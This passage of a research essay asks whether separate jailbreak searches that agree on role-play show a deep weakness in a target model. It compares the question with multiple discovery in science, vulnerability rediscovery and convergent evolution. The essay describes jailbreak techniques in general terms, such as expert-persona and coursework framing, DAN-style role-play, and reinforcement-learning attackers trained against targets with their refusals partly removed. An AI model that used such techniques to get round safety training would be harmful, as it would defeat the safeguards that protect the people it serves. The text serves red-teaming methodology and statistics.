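### Many attackers from one model

A newer claim comes from Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They trained attacker models by reinforcement learning, with a separate attacker for each harmful request. When a target refuses almost everything, such an attacker gets no reward and learns nothing. So they first fine-tuned the target to stop refusing, and saved the change in its weights. By adding back only part of the change, they could make targets of intermediate difficulty:

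weights at stage k = W₀ + (k/K) × ΔW

Here W₀ is the original target's weights, ΔW is the change that removes refusals, and K is the number of steps, normally five. Training starts at k = K, where the target refuses very little. When the judge's scores for the attacker's latest batch of prompts average 60 out of 100, k drops by one. At k = 0, the attacker attacks the original target.

Burzyński and colleagues looked closely at the attacks on Gemma 4 31B with reasoning turned on. They trained twelve attackers, three for each of four requests. Across runs and requests, the successful prompts often gave the target an authoritative role, such as a scientist, professor or tutor, and presented the request as teaching or coursework. Some runs hardly ever succeeded, so these prompts come from fewer than twelve attackers. The paper gives no count of the prompts that used each role.

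The attackers trained separately, but they all began as copies of the same model, Qwen3.5 9B. Training also penalized them for moving away from how the original model would write. If Qwen tends to mention professors and tutors when asked to write a persuasive request, a dozen copies of it will probably do the same.

Burzyński and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate experiment, which included three runs without one that could help test this. Those runs scored about as well as runs with a moderate penalty, although two of them ended up producing nearly the same prompt every time. It would be easy to check whether they had also settled on an expert role. This would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting model, but the attackers would still have a common origin because these runs also started from Qwen.

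There is also some evidence that the target affected which prompts the attacker used. In one successful run, the early prompts described openly adversarial scenarios, and the attacker moved towards academic and educational ones as the target became harder to persuade. Qwen's habits alone would not obviously explain this change. However, this is a single run, and the target could only influence the choice among the kinds of prompt that Qwen was able to suggest.

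To help separate the attacker's existing habits from what it learned in training, one could give the starting model the same instructions before any training on the target and count how often it already uses an expert role. If the share were 70% before training and 80% after, the agreement between attackers would be weak evidence about Gemma. A rise from 5% to 80% would be much more informative. Burzyński and colleagues already have something close to this baseline. To choose difficult requests, they sampled thousands of prompts from a Qwen attacker that had been lightly fine-tuned not to refuse but had received no reinforcement learning, and none succeeded on the chosen requests. If many of those failed prompts also used expert roles, then the role alone is not enough to get past the target.

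Testing a second attacker family would show whether the pattern comes from Qwen. The most informative design would train two unrelated attackers against each of two unrelated targets. If both attackers learn a pattern against only one of the targets, it probably depends on that target. A pattern that only one attacker uses, but uses against both targets, probably comes from that attacker. Burzyński and colleagues list their reliance on one attacker model as a limitation. Changing the family may help less than expected, however, because models from different companies also have much in common.

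### How alike different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 replies from each model to each request. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between replies from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Replies to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers suggest that shared training data, or training on text written by other models, might be responsible, but they could not check this because companies keep the details private.

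Those numbers make the models look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed replies from 43 models in the original study's wider set of more than 70. It found that two replies to the same request have a similarity score of about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, length and tone. Some excess similarity remained, as pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. But neither study had a human comparison, so they don't show whether models repeat one another more than people do.

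Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity. Role-play could be a similar answer, the first idea that comes up when a human or a model looks for a way round a refusal. When the researchers asked for something less predictable, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, averaged over twelve topics. An easy, similar test would be to tell attacker models to avoid familiar jailbreaks. If the models kept returning to role-play after many failures with other patterns, habit would be a less convincing explanation.

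Models' errors are easier to compare than their ideas, because each question has a correct answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known relationship, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The fact that two attacking models come from different companies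 is therefore poor evidence that they reason independently.

Studies of research ideas support this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that, across model families, models' ideas covered a much narrower range than those of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals with published papers and found that, even when both addressed the same problem, the models almost never proposed the approach the humans had taken. Writing jailbreaks may differ from planning research, but if these findings apply to both, a match between a person and a model would be more surprising than a match between two models, provided the model had not read about the person's attack.

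### Objective, benchmark and judge

Attackers with nothing else in common may still find the same attack because they are rewarded for the same thing. The judge in the Qwen experiments gave no credit for general discussion. It required a technically credible answer and gave more points for concrete detail. Asking a professor for a full worked explanation is a natural way to get that kind of answer from a chatbot, whatever its safety training. The attackers' prompts asked for detailed technical replies at every stage of the run that Burzyński and colleagues followed, which fits this explanation. All the requests concerned dangerous chemicals, explosives or drugs, so the experiment would be worth repeating with requests that don't call for expertise, such as requests for abusive messages.

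A shared benchmark can also affect which attacks a system keeps. AutoRedTeamer tests each new attack on part of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and revises any attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time. Its main evaluation also uses HarmBench. Two systems that screened attacks this way could end up with similar libraries because they had filtered out the same attacks using the same requests. The failed proposals would show whether that had happened, but researchers seldom have a reason to publish them.

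Burzyński and colleagues had five other models rescore a sample of their results. Different judges agreed on 78 to 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while the original judge agreed with itself 93% of the time. The original judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the targets, and the other judges tended to score that target's replies lower. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted errors that it would also have made. Using a different judge is therefore a useful check, but a judge from a related model may repeat the same mistakes, and only a human expert can give a definitive verdict on technical answers.

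### The role-play discoveries again

Of the three role-play discoveries at the start, the spy-thriller prompt from Nasr and colleagues looks the least independent. A language model wrote it in 2025, more than two years after DAN began to spread, so its training data could have included many role-play jailbreaks. Inspecting that data would show whether it did. The forum users and the gradient-based AutoDAN look more independent of each other, because AutoDAN did not start from an existing jailbreak and the users did not calculate gradients. Their clearest link is AutoDAN's objective of getting the model to begin its reply by agreeing, an idea GCG took from human jailbreaks. Vicuna's tuning data may be another link. Both also had many ordinary stories to draw on, and how far that alone could explain the match depends on how often people and programs turn to fiction when there is no refusal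 to get past.

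## Estimating how often separate searches would agree anyway

People like telling stories and chatbots readily continue them, so fiction would turn up in many searches even if the target were not especially vulnerable to it. We need a null model to judge whether agreement on role-play is surprising. It estimates how much agreement to expect if the claimed deep cause were absent. Scholars of science have debated similar calculations for decades, because scientists also make the same discoveries independently.

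### Counting simultaneous discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They collected the cases from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, medicine and other fields. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and sunspots (four observers, all in 1611). Ogburn and Thomas suggested that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a culture has the ingredients for it.

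The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases multiples, and called a discovery made only once a singleton. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) reports on 264 multiples that he and Elinor Barber examined. Most had two discoverers, but 11 had six or more. Merton concluded that multiples are the normal case and that singletons need a special explanation. He even proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later found for themselves. Merton also argued that scientists often drop a project when they learn that a rival has finished it, so some apparent singletons are multiples that were cut short.

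The words "in principle" make this hard to test, because even when only one person makes a discovery, Merton can say that someone else would have made it eventually. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) acknowledged that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many competent people it takes to make a discovery likely.

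Jailbreak research has the same gap, because searches in which role-play failed are documented much less often than searches in which it worked.

### Price's blindfolded apple pickers

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce counts much like Merton's. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of the 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples get several hands and some get none. If the average number of hands per apple is μ, the probability that a particular apple gets exactly k hands is close to the Poisson formula:

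P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

With as many people as apples, μ is 1. The table compares the result with Merton's counts.

| Discoverers | Merton's multiples | Expected among 1,000 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot be counted | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same formula to several lists, including a larger one of his own, and got averages of about one. He argued that chance explained the pattern better than the idea that discoveries become inevitable when the time is right.

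The counts of multiple discoveries that Merton took as a sign of inevitability also fit Price's model, in which 37% of the available discoveries are never made and another 37% are made by only one person each.

However, the fit is not strong evidence for Price's model. Nobody has counted the cases in the rows for zero and one discoverer, which would settle the argument. The bottom row also fits badly, with 11 cases where the model expects fewer than one, probably because some discoveries are easier to make than others. Unlike the blindfolded pickers, people can also hear about a discovery and stop looking for it. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that a model in which each discovery makes repeats of it less likely describes the historical record better.

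Separate searches could keep finding role-play jailbreaks because something about the target model makes them easy to find, or because the searchers all happen to try role-play. A count of rediscoveries does not distinguish between these explanations.

### What the lists get wrong

Critics also doubted whether the listed discoveries were the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that many entries name a general type of invention that can cover quite different inventions. The 1922 list has a single entry for the steamboat, with five claimants. Its entry for the flying machine puts the Wright brothers alongside Samuel Langley, whose piloted aircraft crashed on both attempts in 1903. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the list was later "pilloried for imprecision" about what counts as a match. Researchers who put gibberish suffixes and translated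 requests in one category of jailbreak are open to the same criticism.

Some discoveries are also more complete than others. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, gives the example of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895 using a variant of the Crookes tube, then common laboratory equipment. Two Americans had made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes noticed that photographic plates fogged near his tube and returned them to the manufacturer as defective. This counts as one discovery if discoverers must understand what they have seen, and as three if they need not. Similarly, an automated search can produce a successful prompt that nobody reads or labels.

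Newton and Leibniz accused each other of plagiarism, although historians now generally agree that they worked separately. But even discoverers who didn't copy each other usually had a great deal in common. Merton called discoveries independent if neither scientist had got the discovery from the other, and he explained these multiple discoveries by shared knowledge and shared problems. He wrote that scientists far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Citing Merton to show that agreement between searches points to a deep weakness in the target therefore reverses his argument, because his examples are mostly evidence of common sources.

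The First World War provides a rough test of how much contact between scientists matters. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of how the war split the world's scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two camps' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, whereas they should have stayed similar if scientists worked on the same problems simply because those problems were ready to be solved. This suggests that a good part of the earlier similarity came from reading one another's work. It does not prove that the camps made fewer of the same discoveries, because titles show what people worked on rather than what they found.

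The lists also select for fame. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies in which two or more teams had invented almost every one at about the same time. Clancy looks instead for studies that cover all the work in a field, and the rates are far lower:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten by the time they finished.
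- In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its results in one confidential database before publication, Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins had been worked out by more than one team.
- In evolutionary medicine, more than one paper introduced the same important new term in the same year for 5.6% of terms. Clancy thinks this is too high as a measure of independent discovery because some authors published several papers with the same term.
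- US patent officials ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, out of roughly 6.3 million successful applications, or 0.02%.

These rates and Lemley's can both be right, because more people pursue important discoveries. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. The telephone was also an obviously valuable invention, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025).

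Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2 to 3% chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, which might be realistic for an important idea, that chance is only 12%. So a few prominent ideas may be close to inevitable even though most are not. A famous jailbreak such as DAN is probably one of those few, like the telephone, so its rediscovery is weak evidence of how often separate searches agree in general.

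Michaël Bikard (2020) identified multiples more systematically. When later papers repeatedly cite the same two papers together inside one pair of brackets, he takes this as a sign that both reported the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers have unusually similar texts, and journals often published them back to back. His method avoids the vagueness of the 1922 list because specialists in the field have, in effect, done the matching. But it only works for papers cited at least five times, so Bikard's pairs are also selected for prominence and can't provide an overall rate.

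### What agreement proves

Independent rediscovery might mean that the finding is true, that existing knowledge had made the problem solvable, or that the discoverers had the same training and tools. Merton thought that independent rediscovery helps to confirm a finding, but he added that people have sometimes arrived at the same error independently. Many phrenologists and astrologers also agreed with one another on claims that were false.

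In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s, is the statement that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a certain quantity, the permanent, for large tables of numbers. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Each proof establishes the result by itself, so the theorem would be just as certain if only one company had released a proof.

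The coincidence may show that two companies' models had reached the level needed for this problem at about the same time. Those models had also learned from much of the same mathematical literature. None of this is evidence about whether VP equals VNP.

A jailbreak is similar in that one successful prompt shows the model can be made to give a forbidden answer, once a competent person has read the reply. People cite agreement between searches to support the further claim that the weakness is deep, but no tool can check that claim the way Lean checks a proof. That claim would need evidence about how the model works or how it was trained.

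Findings made with shared tools can still be true. Several people saw fogged plates or odd pictures because they all used the same kind of tube, and real X-rays caused what they saw. But once one person had seen the effect, another person with the same kind of tube added little evidence about how widespread it was in nature. Similarly, when a second attacker built on the same language model as the first finds the same vulnerability, it adds little evidence about how widespread that vulnerability is.

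### How often people rediscover software flaws

Computer security researchers have their own estimates of how often software flaws are rediscovered. These estimates matter because a government agency that keeps a flaw secret to use it for spying risks someone else finding it.

Andy Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) used Microsoft's security bulletins, which credit the people who reported each flaw, and found that about 8% of the flaws had more than one independent finder. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system. It estimated that 15 to 20% were found at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of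 the research organisation RAND, used a private collection of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year.

The studies counted different things:

| Study | Who could count as a second finder | Likely effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Someone credited in the same bulletin | Too low, because people who found the flaw later or kept quiet are missing |
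| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Someone whose report the developer marked as a duplicate | High, because many people search these popular products, often for rewards |
| Ablon and Bogart | Someone who made the flaw public | Low, because other secret users are missing and the collection may favour flaws that are hard to find |

The rediscovery rate also depends on the length of the study. Ablon and Bogart found a rate of under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. In Herr and colleagues' data, 13.9% of Android flaws had a second finder within 60 days. A rediscovery rate therefore means little without the period and some idea of how many people were looking, and the same is true of a report that a jailbreak was found "again and again".

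We can't simply apply these percentages to jailbreaks, because the criteria for matching software flaws are much stricter. Two reports of the same software flaw usually concern the same piece of code, and one correction fixes both, whereas a developer might block one role-play prompt without affecting another that shares only its general idea.

Rediscovery mostly measures how easy a flaw is to find. A dozen people may report an obvious mistake in one line of code that a programmer can fix in an afternoon, while a much deeper flaw can go unnoticed for decades. Meltdown, a way of reading protected memory, exploited a basic design feature of Intel processors that dated back to the 1990s. Three teams found it independently at around the same time in 2017. By then, other research had drawn attention to that part of processor design, which made the flaw easier to find. Engineers knew that Meltdown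 was a design problem because they understood how the processors worked, not because several teams had found it.

AI tools could make duplicate reports much more common. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in 90% of its runs on a program. Two people who run it separately will both find that flaw 81% of the time. If the model finds a different flaw in only 5% of runs, both will find it 0.25% of the time. Duplicates will therefore be concentrated among the flaws that the model finds easily. A developer who receives twenty copies of one report learns that the flaw is real, but learns more about the tool than about the software from the other nineteen.

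Developers could measure this effect by asking which tool, if any, produced each report. They could then compare how often two reports match when they come from the same AI tool, from different AI tools, or from an AI tool and a person working without one. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors across companies, which suggests that reports from different AI tools may be less independent than one would hope.

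### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two searches each return one pattern, and each returns pattern i with probability p_i. If neither influences the other, the chance that they match is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If two searches each pick one of ten equally likely patterns, they agree 10% of the time. But searchers favour some patterns over others. If they choose among four patterns with probabilities of 50, 30, 10 and 10%, the chance of a match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 36%. The searches can agree this often even if the target's weaknesses don't affect which patterns they pick.

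Two searches that tend to propose different patterns agree less often. If the second search has shares q_i, the chance of a match is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ and so on. When it has the same four shares in reverse order, so that it rarely proposes the patterns the first proposes most, the chance of a match falls from 36% to 16%. A match between a person and a gradient search can therefore be more informative than a match between two copies of one attacker model, even if all of them find role-play.

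**Broad categories.** The BELLS-O scheme sorts 13 techniques into three categories. If all 13 are equally likely, two searches find the same technique about 8% of the time. They agree on the category at least 33% of the time, however the techniques are divided among the three.

**Several results per search.** Most papers report more than one successful pattern. Suppose each of two searches reports five patterns out of twenty that are equally likely. There are 15,504 ways to choose five from twenty, and 3,003 of them avoid all five of the other search's patterns. The chance of at least one match is therefore

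1 − 3,003/15,504 = 81%

On average, the searches will have 1.25 patterns in common by chance. Three or more in common would be more interesting, since that happens by chance only 7% of the time.

**Several teams.** With more searches, there are more pairs that could match. If five teams each report one of ten equally likely patterns, at least two of them will agree about 70% of the time. A paper reporting that two teams found the same pattern should therefore include how many other teams were looking. Chance agreement is less likely if the pattern and the two teams are specified beforehand. With the same ten patterns, the chance that two particular teams both report role-play is only 1%.

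Each search produces many prompts, and two of the three role-play discoveries rest on only a few examples. If 1% of a program's prompts mention fiction, a batch of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one that does. Showing an example is therefore much weaker evidence than giving the share of prompts that mention fiction.

All of these calculations use equal or invented shares. Equal shares usually understate how often searches will agree, for the same reason that Price's model predicted too few discoveries with six or more discoverers. A better estimate requires knowing what the searches tend to propose.

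We also need to know how often each kind of proposal works, because papers mostly report successes. If a search proposes pattern i with probability p_i and it succeeds with probability s_i, the pattern's share of the successes is

p_i × s_i ÷ (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …)

An attacker might use role-play in 60% of its prompts and an unusual encoding in 5%. Suppose role-play works 5% of the time, the encoding works 20% of the time, and nothing else works. Then 3% of all its prompts are successful role-play prompts and 1% are successful encoded ones. Role-play makes up three quarters of the successes, although the target is four times as vulnerable to the encoding. If two attackers like this one each report a randomly chosen success, both will report role-play 56% of the time. Someone who saw only the reports would probably mistake role-play for the target's biggest weakness.

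The remedy is to log every attempt, including the failures, so that anyone can divide a pattern's successes by the number of times the attacker tried it. Merton found this number missing from the history of science, but a program can record it with almost no extra work.

### Comparing proposals before and after feedback

The most direct way to estimate a search's tendencies is to look at what it proposes before it has any information about the target. Biologists use null models for the same purpose, but they can't rerun evolution without selection. Jailbreak researchers can come close to running their searches that way.

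The experimenter collects a few hundred prompts from the attacker before the target has seen any of them, and the same number from the end of a normal search. People then label both batches without knowing which is which. If role-play was already common in the early batch, it came from the attacker, but if it became common only later, something in the search favoured it.

That something may not be the target. The earlier self-play experiment showed that an attacker trained on its own can narrow to a few themes, perhaps partly because training strengthens whatever it happened to succeed with first. So the control needs a third batch, from an equally long search whose feedback contains no information about which prompts worked. The experimenter could, for example, shuffle the target's scores among the prompts before the attacker receives them. An attacker that narrows under shuffled scores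 will tend to settle on the patterns it already favoured, and two such attackers will often agree.

The figures below are invented, but they show how to read the result for two attackers from different model families.

| Prompts collected | Attacker A: role-play | Attacker B: role-play | Chance that both use role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| After shuffled feedback | 55% | 45% | 25% |
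| After real feedback | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Existing habits alone would make separate searches agree on role-play 12% of the time, and the narrowing that occurs in any long search would raise this to 25%. The further rise to 72% depends on the target's replies and the judge's scores. Each kind of run would need to be repeated, because a single run can drift far by chance.

The shuffled scores do not separate the effects of the target's refusals from those of the judge's biases, such as a preference for technical detail. To check, the experimenter can run the search against a copy of the target fine-tuned to remove its refusals, using a judge that gives graded scores so that the attackers can still improve. If the attackers also move towards expert roles in this test, the refusals are not the reason.

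Burzyński and colleagues already have much of what this requires, because their targets become harder in stages. Counting the expert roles at each stage, across all twelve attackers, would show whether the pattern spread as the refusals came back. Extra training could also explain such a spread, since the attackers had more of it at each later stage. A comparison group that trained on only the easiest target for the same length of time would separate the effect of training from that of harder targets.

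The control is harder to apply to people. An experimenter could ask volunteers to write down their first five ideas for getting round a refusal, then let them try those ideas on a model and record what they switch to. But many volunteers will already have heard of role-play jailbreaks, so the experiment would measure today's habits rather than those of the people who first used role-play on ChatGPT. For the gradient-based AutoDAN, the equivalent control is the earlier test with the jailbreak objective turned off.

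A strategy missing from a small first batch may still turn up often in a longer search. If none of 200 early prompts uses role-play, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a search that tries thousands of prompts would propose role-play dozens of times, even without feedback from the target model.

The target may still be vulnerable to a pattern that has a high share at the start. An attacker model may favour role-play because its training data described people using the technique successfully on older chatbots, in which case its habits contain some real information about chatbots in general. But that information came from the earlier discoveries. If the attacker proposes role-play 95% of the time before it has contacted the target, its arrival at role-play adds almost no evidence beyond those discoveries, even if every one of those prompts succeeds.

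## What biologists ask for before they infer from convergence

Dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) both descend from land animals and came to look like fast-swimming fish. Biologists have long treated such resemblances as evidence of natural selection, because it is hard to think of anything else that would give a mammal and a reptile the same shape. In *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, Losos (2011) agrees that selection is often responsible, but describes several other ways species can end up alike. Biologists have developed checks for these, and most of the checks also work for jailbreaks.

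### Counting origins instead of species

Biologists call a feature shared by two species homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it arose separately in each line of descent. Parallel evolution usually means that the feature arose separately in relatives that started out alike and changed in the same way. The definition is more exact for proteins. According to *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (Allard and Kumar, 2026), a shared change is parallel if both lineages began with the same amino acid at that position, and convergent if they began with different ones.

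Telling inheritance from separate origins takes a family tree. Suppose that ten species of desert rodent hop on their hind legs while their relatives walk:

```
common ancestor (walks)
├── American branch
│   ├── hopping begins: species 1 to 6 all hop
│   └── three relatives, all walk
└── Asian branch
    ├── hopping begins: species 7 to 10 all hop
    └── five relatives, all walk
```

In the simplest history, hopping began twice, so the ten hopping species represent two origins. If it had begun only once, in an ancestor of all eighteen species, both groups of walkers would have had to lose it later, which makes three changes instead of two.

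The number of separate origins greatly affects how strong the evidence is that deserts favour hopping. If deserts have no effect, and a lineage that evolves hopping is equally likely to live in a desert or elsewhere, the chance that ten separate origins would all occur in deserts is 1 in 1,024. For two origins, it is 1 in 4.

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein argued that closely related species can't be counted as independent evidence. He imagined forty species in two groups of twenty close relatives. Two traits, such as brain size and body size, might be strongly correlated across all forty species entirely because of one old difference between the two groups' ancestors. His solution was to compare neighbouring branches of the tree and ask whether a difference in one trait goes with a difference in the other. Those differences arose after the branches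 split, so each is separate evidence.

Real evolutionary trees can leave it unclear whether a trait evolved once or several times. Most bats echolocate, finding objects by listening to the echoes of their calls. *Echoes through time* (Greville, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle about the Old World fruit bats, the one family that does not make such calls with the larynx. This family belongs to one of the two main groups of bats, and all the other families in both groups echolocate. Either echolocation began once and the fruit bats lost it, or it began separately in the two groups. Both histories need two changes, so counting changes does not show which is right.

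Then palaeontologists described a 50-million-year-old skull from just outside the group of living bats, with an inner ear like an echolocator's. A single origin of echolocation still requires two evolutionary changes, but separate origins now require at least three. That favours a single origin but doesn't settle the question, and a study of bat embryos points to separate origins. Biologists can therefore disagree even about how many independent cases there are.

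Jailbreaks can also inherit a feature from a common ancestor. When GPTFUZZER makes hundreds of variants of one role-play template, the successful ones are like species 1 to 6, because they all inherit role-play from that template. The twelve attackers that Burzyński and colleagues trained from copies of Qwen are closer to a case of parallel evolution, because they started from the same model but each may have arrived at expert roles independently.

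### Eyes and the machinery behind them

*Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* (2026) objects to calling any two lineages independent, because all living things are related. Eyes are an example of why this objection matters.

Squid and humans both have camera eyes, with a lens that focuses light on a layer of sensitive cells, but the two kinds evolved separately. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in a squid eye they run behind. In 1977, Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that eyes had evolved at least forty times.

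In the 1990s, geneticists discovered that flies, mice and humans all need versions of the same gene, Pax6, to form normal eyes. Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the fly version in parts of a developing fly that would normally become legs, wings or antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse version also produced fly eyes, so Pax6 seems to start eye development, while other genes determine what kind of eye forms.

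Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll call this deep homology. The last common ancestor of flies and mice had Pax6 and probably some simple light-sensitive cells, but neither a camera eye nor a fly's compound eye. Its descendants evolved very different eyes with machinery they had all inherited. The forty origins are still good evidence that animals with this machinery readily evolve eyes, but weaker evidence about what would happen in animals without it.

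Role-play jailbreaks may have a similar history. An attacker model could come up with role-play by itself and still depend on the kind of stories that both it and its target learned from. The jailbreak would then be an independent discovery that relies on shared storytelling, so it would support conclusions only about attackers and targets that learned from similar text.

Biologists disagree about whether parallel evolution and convergence are different things. The traditional view was that close relatives evolve the same trait through the same genes and distant ones through different genes. Jeff Arendt and David Reznick argued in 2008 that close relatives can also use different genes, and distant ones the same gene. Rock pocket mice have evolved dark fur on dark lava in both Arizona and New Mexico. The dark fur comes from changes in a gene called Mc1r in the Arizona mice, but not in the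 New Mexico mice, which belong to the same species. Changes in Mc1r also affect colour in animals as distantly related as mice, birds and lizards. Arendt and Reznick proposed calling all such cases convergence.

The philosopher Trevor Pearce replied in 2012 that a distinction can have grey areas and still be useful, because it matters how much of a resemblance comes from inherited ways of developing. But the distinction is not easy to apply. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026) points out that two mutations in the same gene can produce the same trait through entirely different mechanisms. According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, nobody has studied the genes in most reported cases.

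For jailbreaks, Pearce's view seems the more useful of the two. Knowing that the twelve Qwen attackers began as the same model matters much more than whether they are called parallel or convergent.

### How much resemblance chance produces

Some convergence happens because there are few options. DNA has four letters. If two lineages each replace the A at the same position, and the other three letters are equally likely, they will match a third of the time.

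Sometimes the available variation is biased towards one outcome. Losos gives the example of salamanders, whose number of toes depends partly on how many cells are in the developing limb. Many species have separately gone from five toes to four after their bodies became smaller or their cells larger. A biologist who saw four-toed salamanders in similar habitats might conclude that the habitat favours four toes, when it favours small bodies. Similarly, the expert roles in the Qwen experiments could be a by-product of the judge's preference for technical detail.

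Tristan Stayton used simulations to find out how much resemblance evolution would produce without selection. In each run, the traits of an imaginary species change by small random steps up or down, a process called Brownian motion. When the species splits, the traits of its descendants keep changing in the same way, independently of each other. At the end, the computer counts how often distant relatives have become more alike.

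Stayton, in *Is convergence surprising?*, compared such runs with measurements of real lizard skulls, including those of plant-eating lizards that seem to have converged. The random runs produced as much convergence as the real data, partly because there are so many pairs to compare. Twenty species make 190 pairs, so if each pair has a 1% chance of a striking resemblance, about two pairs will show it. Chance resemblance is also more common when researchers measure only a few traits.

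The lizards' skulls may well be alike because of their diet. The simulations don't prove that the resemblance is accidental, but the amount of resemblance can't establish that diet caused it. A link between skull shape and diet across many separate origins would be better evidence. Losos similarly says that convergence suggests selection only when it occurs in species that live under similar conditions.

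*The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution* (Stayton, 2015) recommends using "convergence" only for the pattern of independently evolved similarity, without implying a cause. It proposes measuring convergence by how much of the distance between two lineages their later evolution has closed, or by how many lineages have entered a particular region of the possible shapes. *What does convergent evolution mean?* (Stayton, 2015) adds that without a null model, even a long list of examples does not necessarily show that convergence is everywhere.

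Published role-play jailbreaks are a list of this kind, and people usually sort them by only one or two features, such as whether the prompt tells a story.

### The genes of bats and dolphins

A dispute about echolocation shows what can happen when the null model is wrong. Dolphins and other toothed whales evolved echolocation separately from bats. By 2010, biologists had found that prestin, a protein that amplifies sound in the inner ear, had changed in some of the same ways in both groups. In 2013, Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues, in *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, asked whether similar convergent changes had occurred across the whole genome.

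They compared 2,326 genes in 22 mammals. For each position in each protein, they calculated how well the data fitted the accepted family tree and a false tree that put the dolphin among the echolocating bats. A gene that fitted the false tree better counted as a sign of convergence. They reported such signs in nearly 200 genes, and stronger signs in hearing genes than expected by chance. They concluded that convergence was "much more pervasive than previously recognized".

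Science News's *Many genes in dolphins and bats evolved in the same way* included a warning that the team's methods were "fundamentally incapable" of separating changes that enabled echolocation from those that made no difference to the animals.

Two years later Thomas and Hahn, in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*, tried a simpler approach. In 6,400 genes, they counted the positions where a bat and a dolphin had separately changed to the same amino acid. Then they did the same with a cow in place of the dolphin. Cows do not echolocate, but they are close relatives of dolphins, so both are equally distant from bats.

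| | Bat and dolphin | Bat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with at least one matching change | 1,372 | 1,951 |
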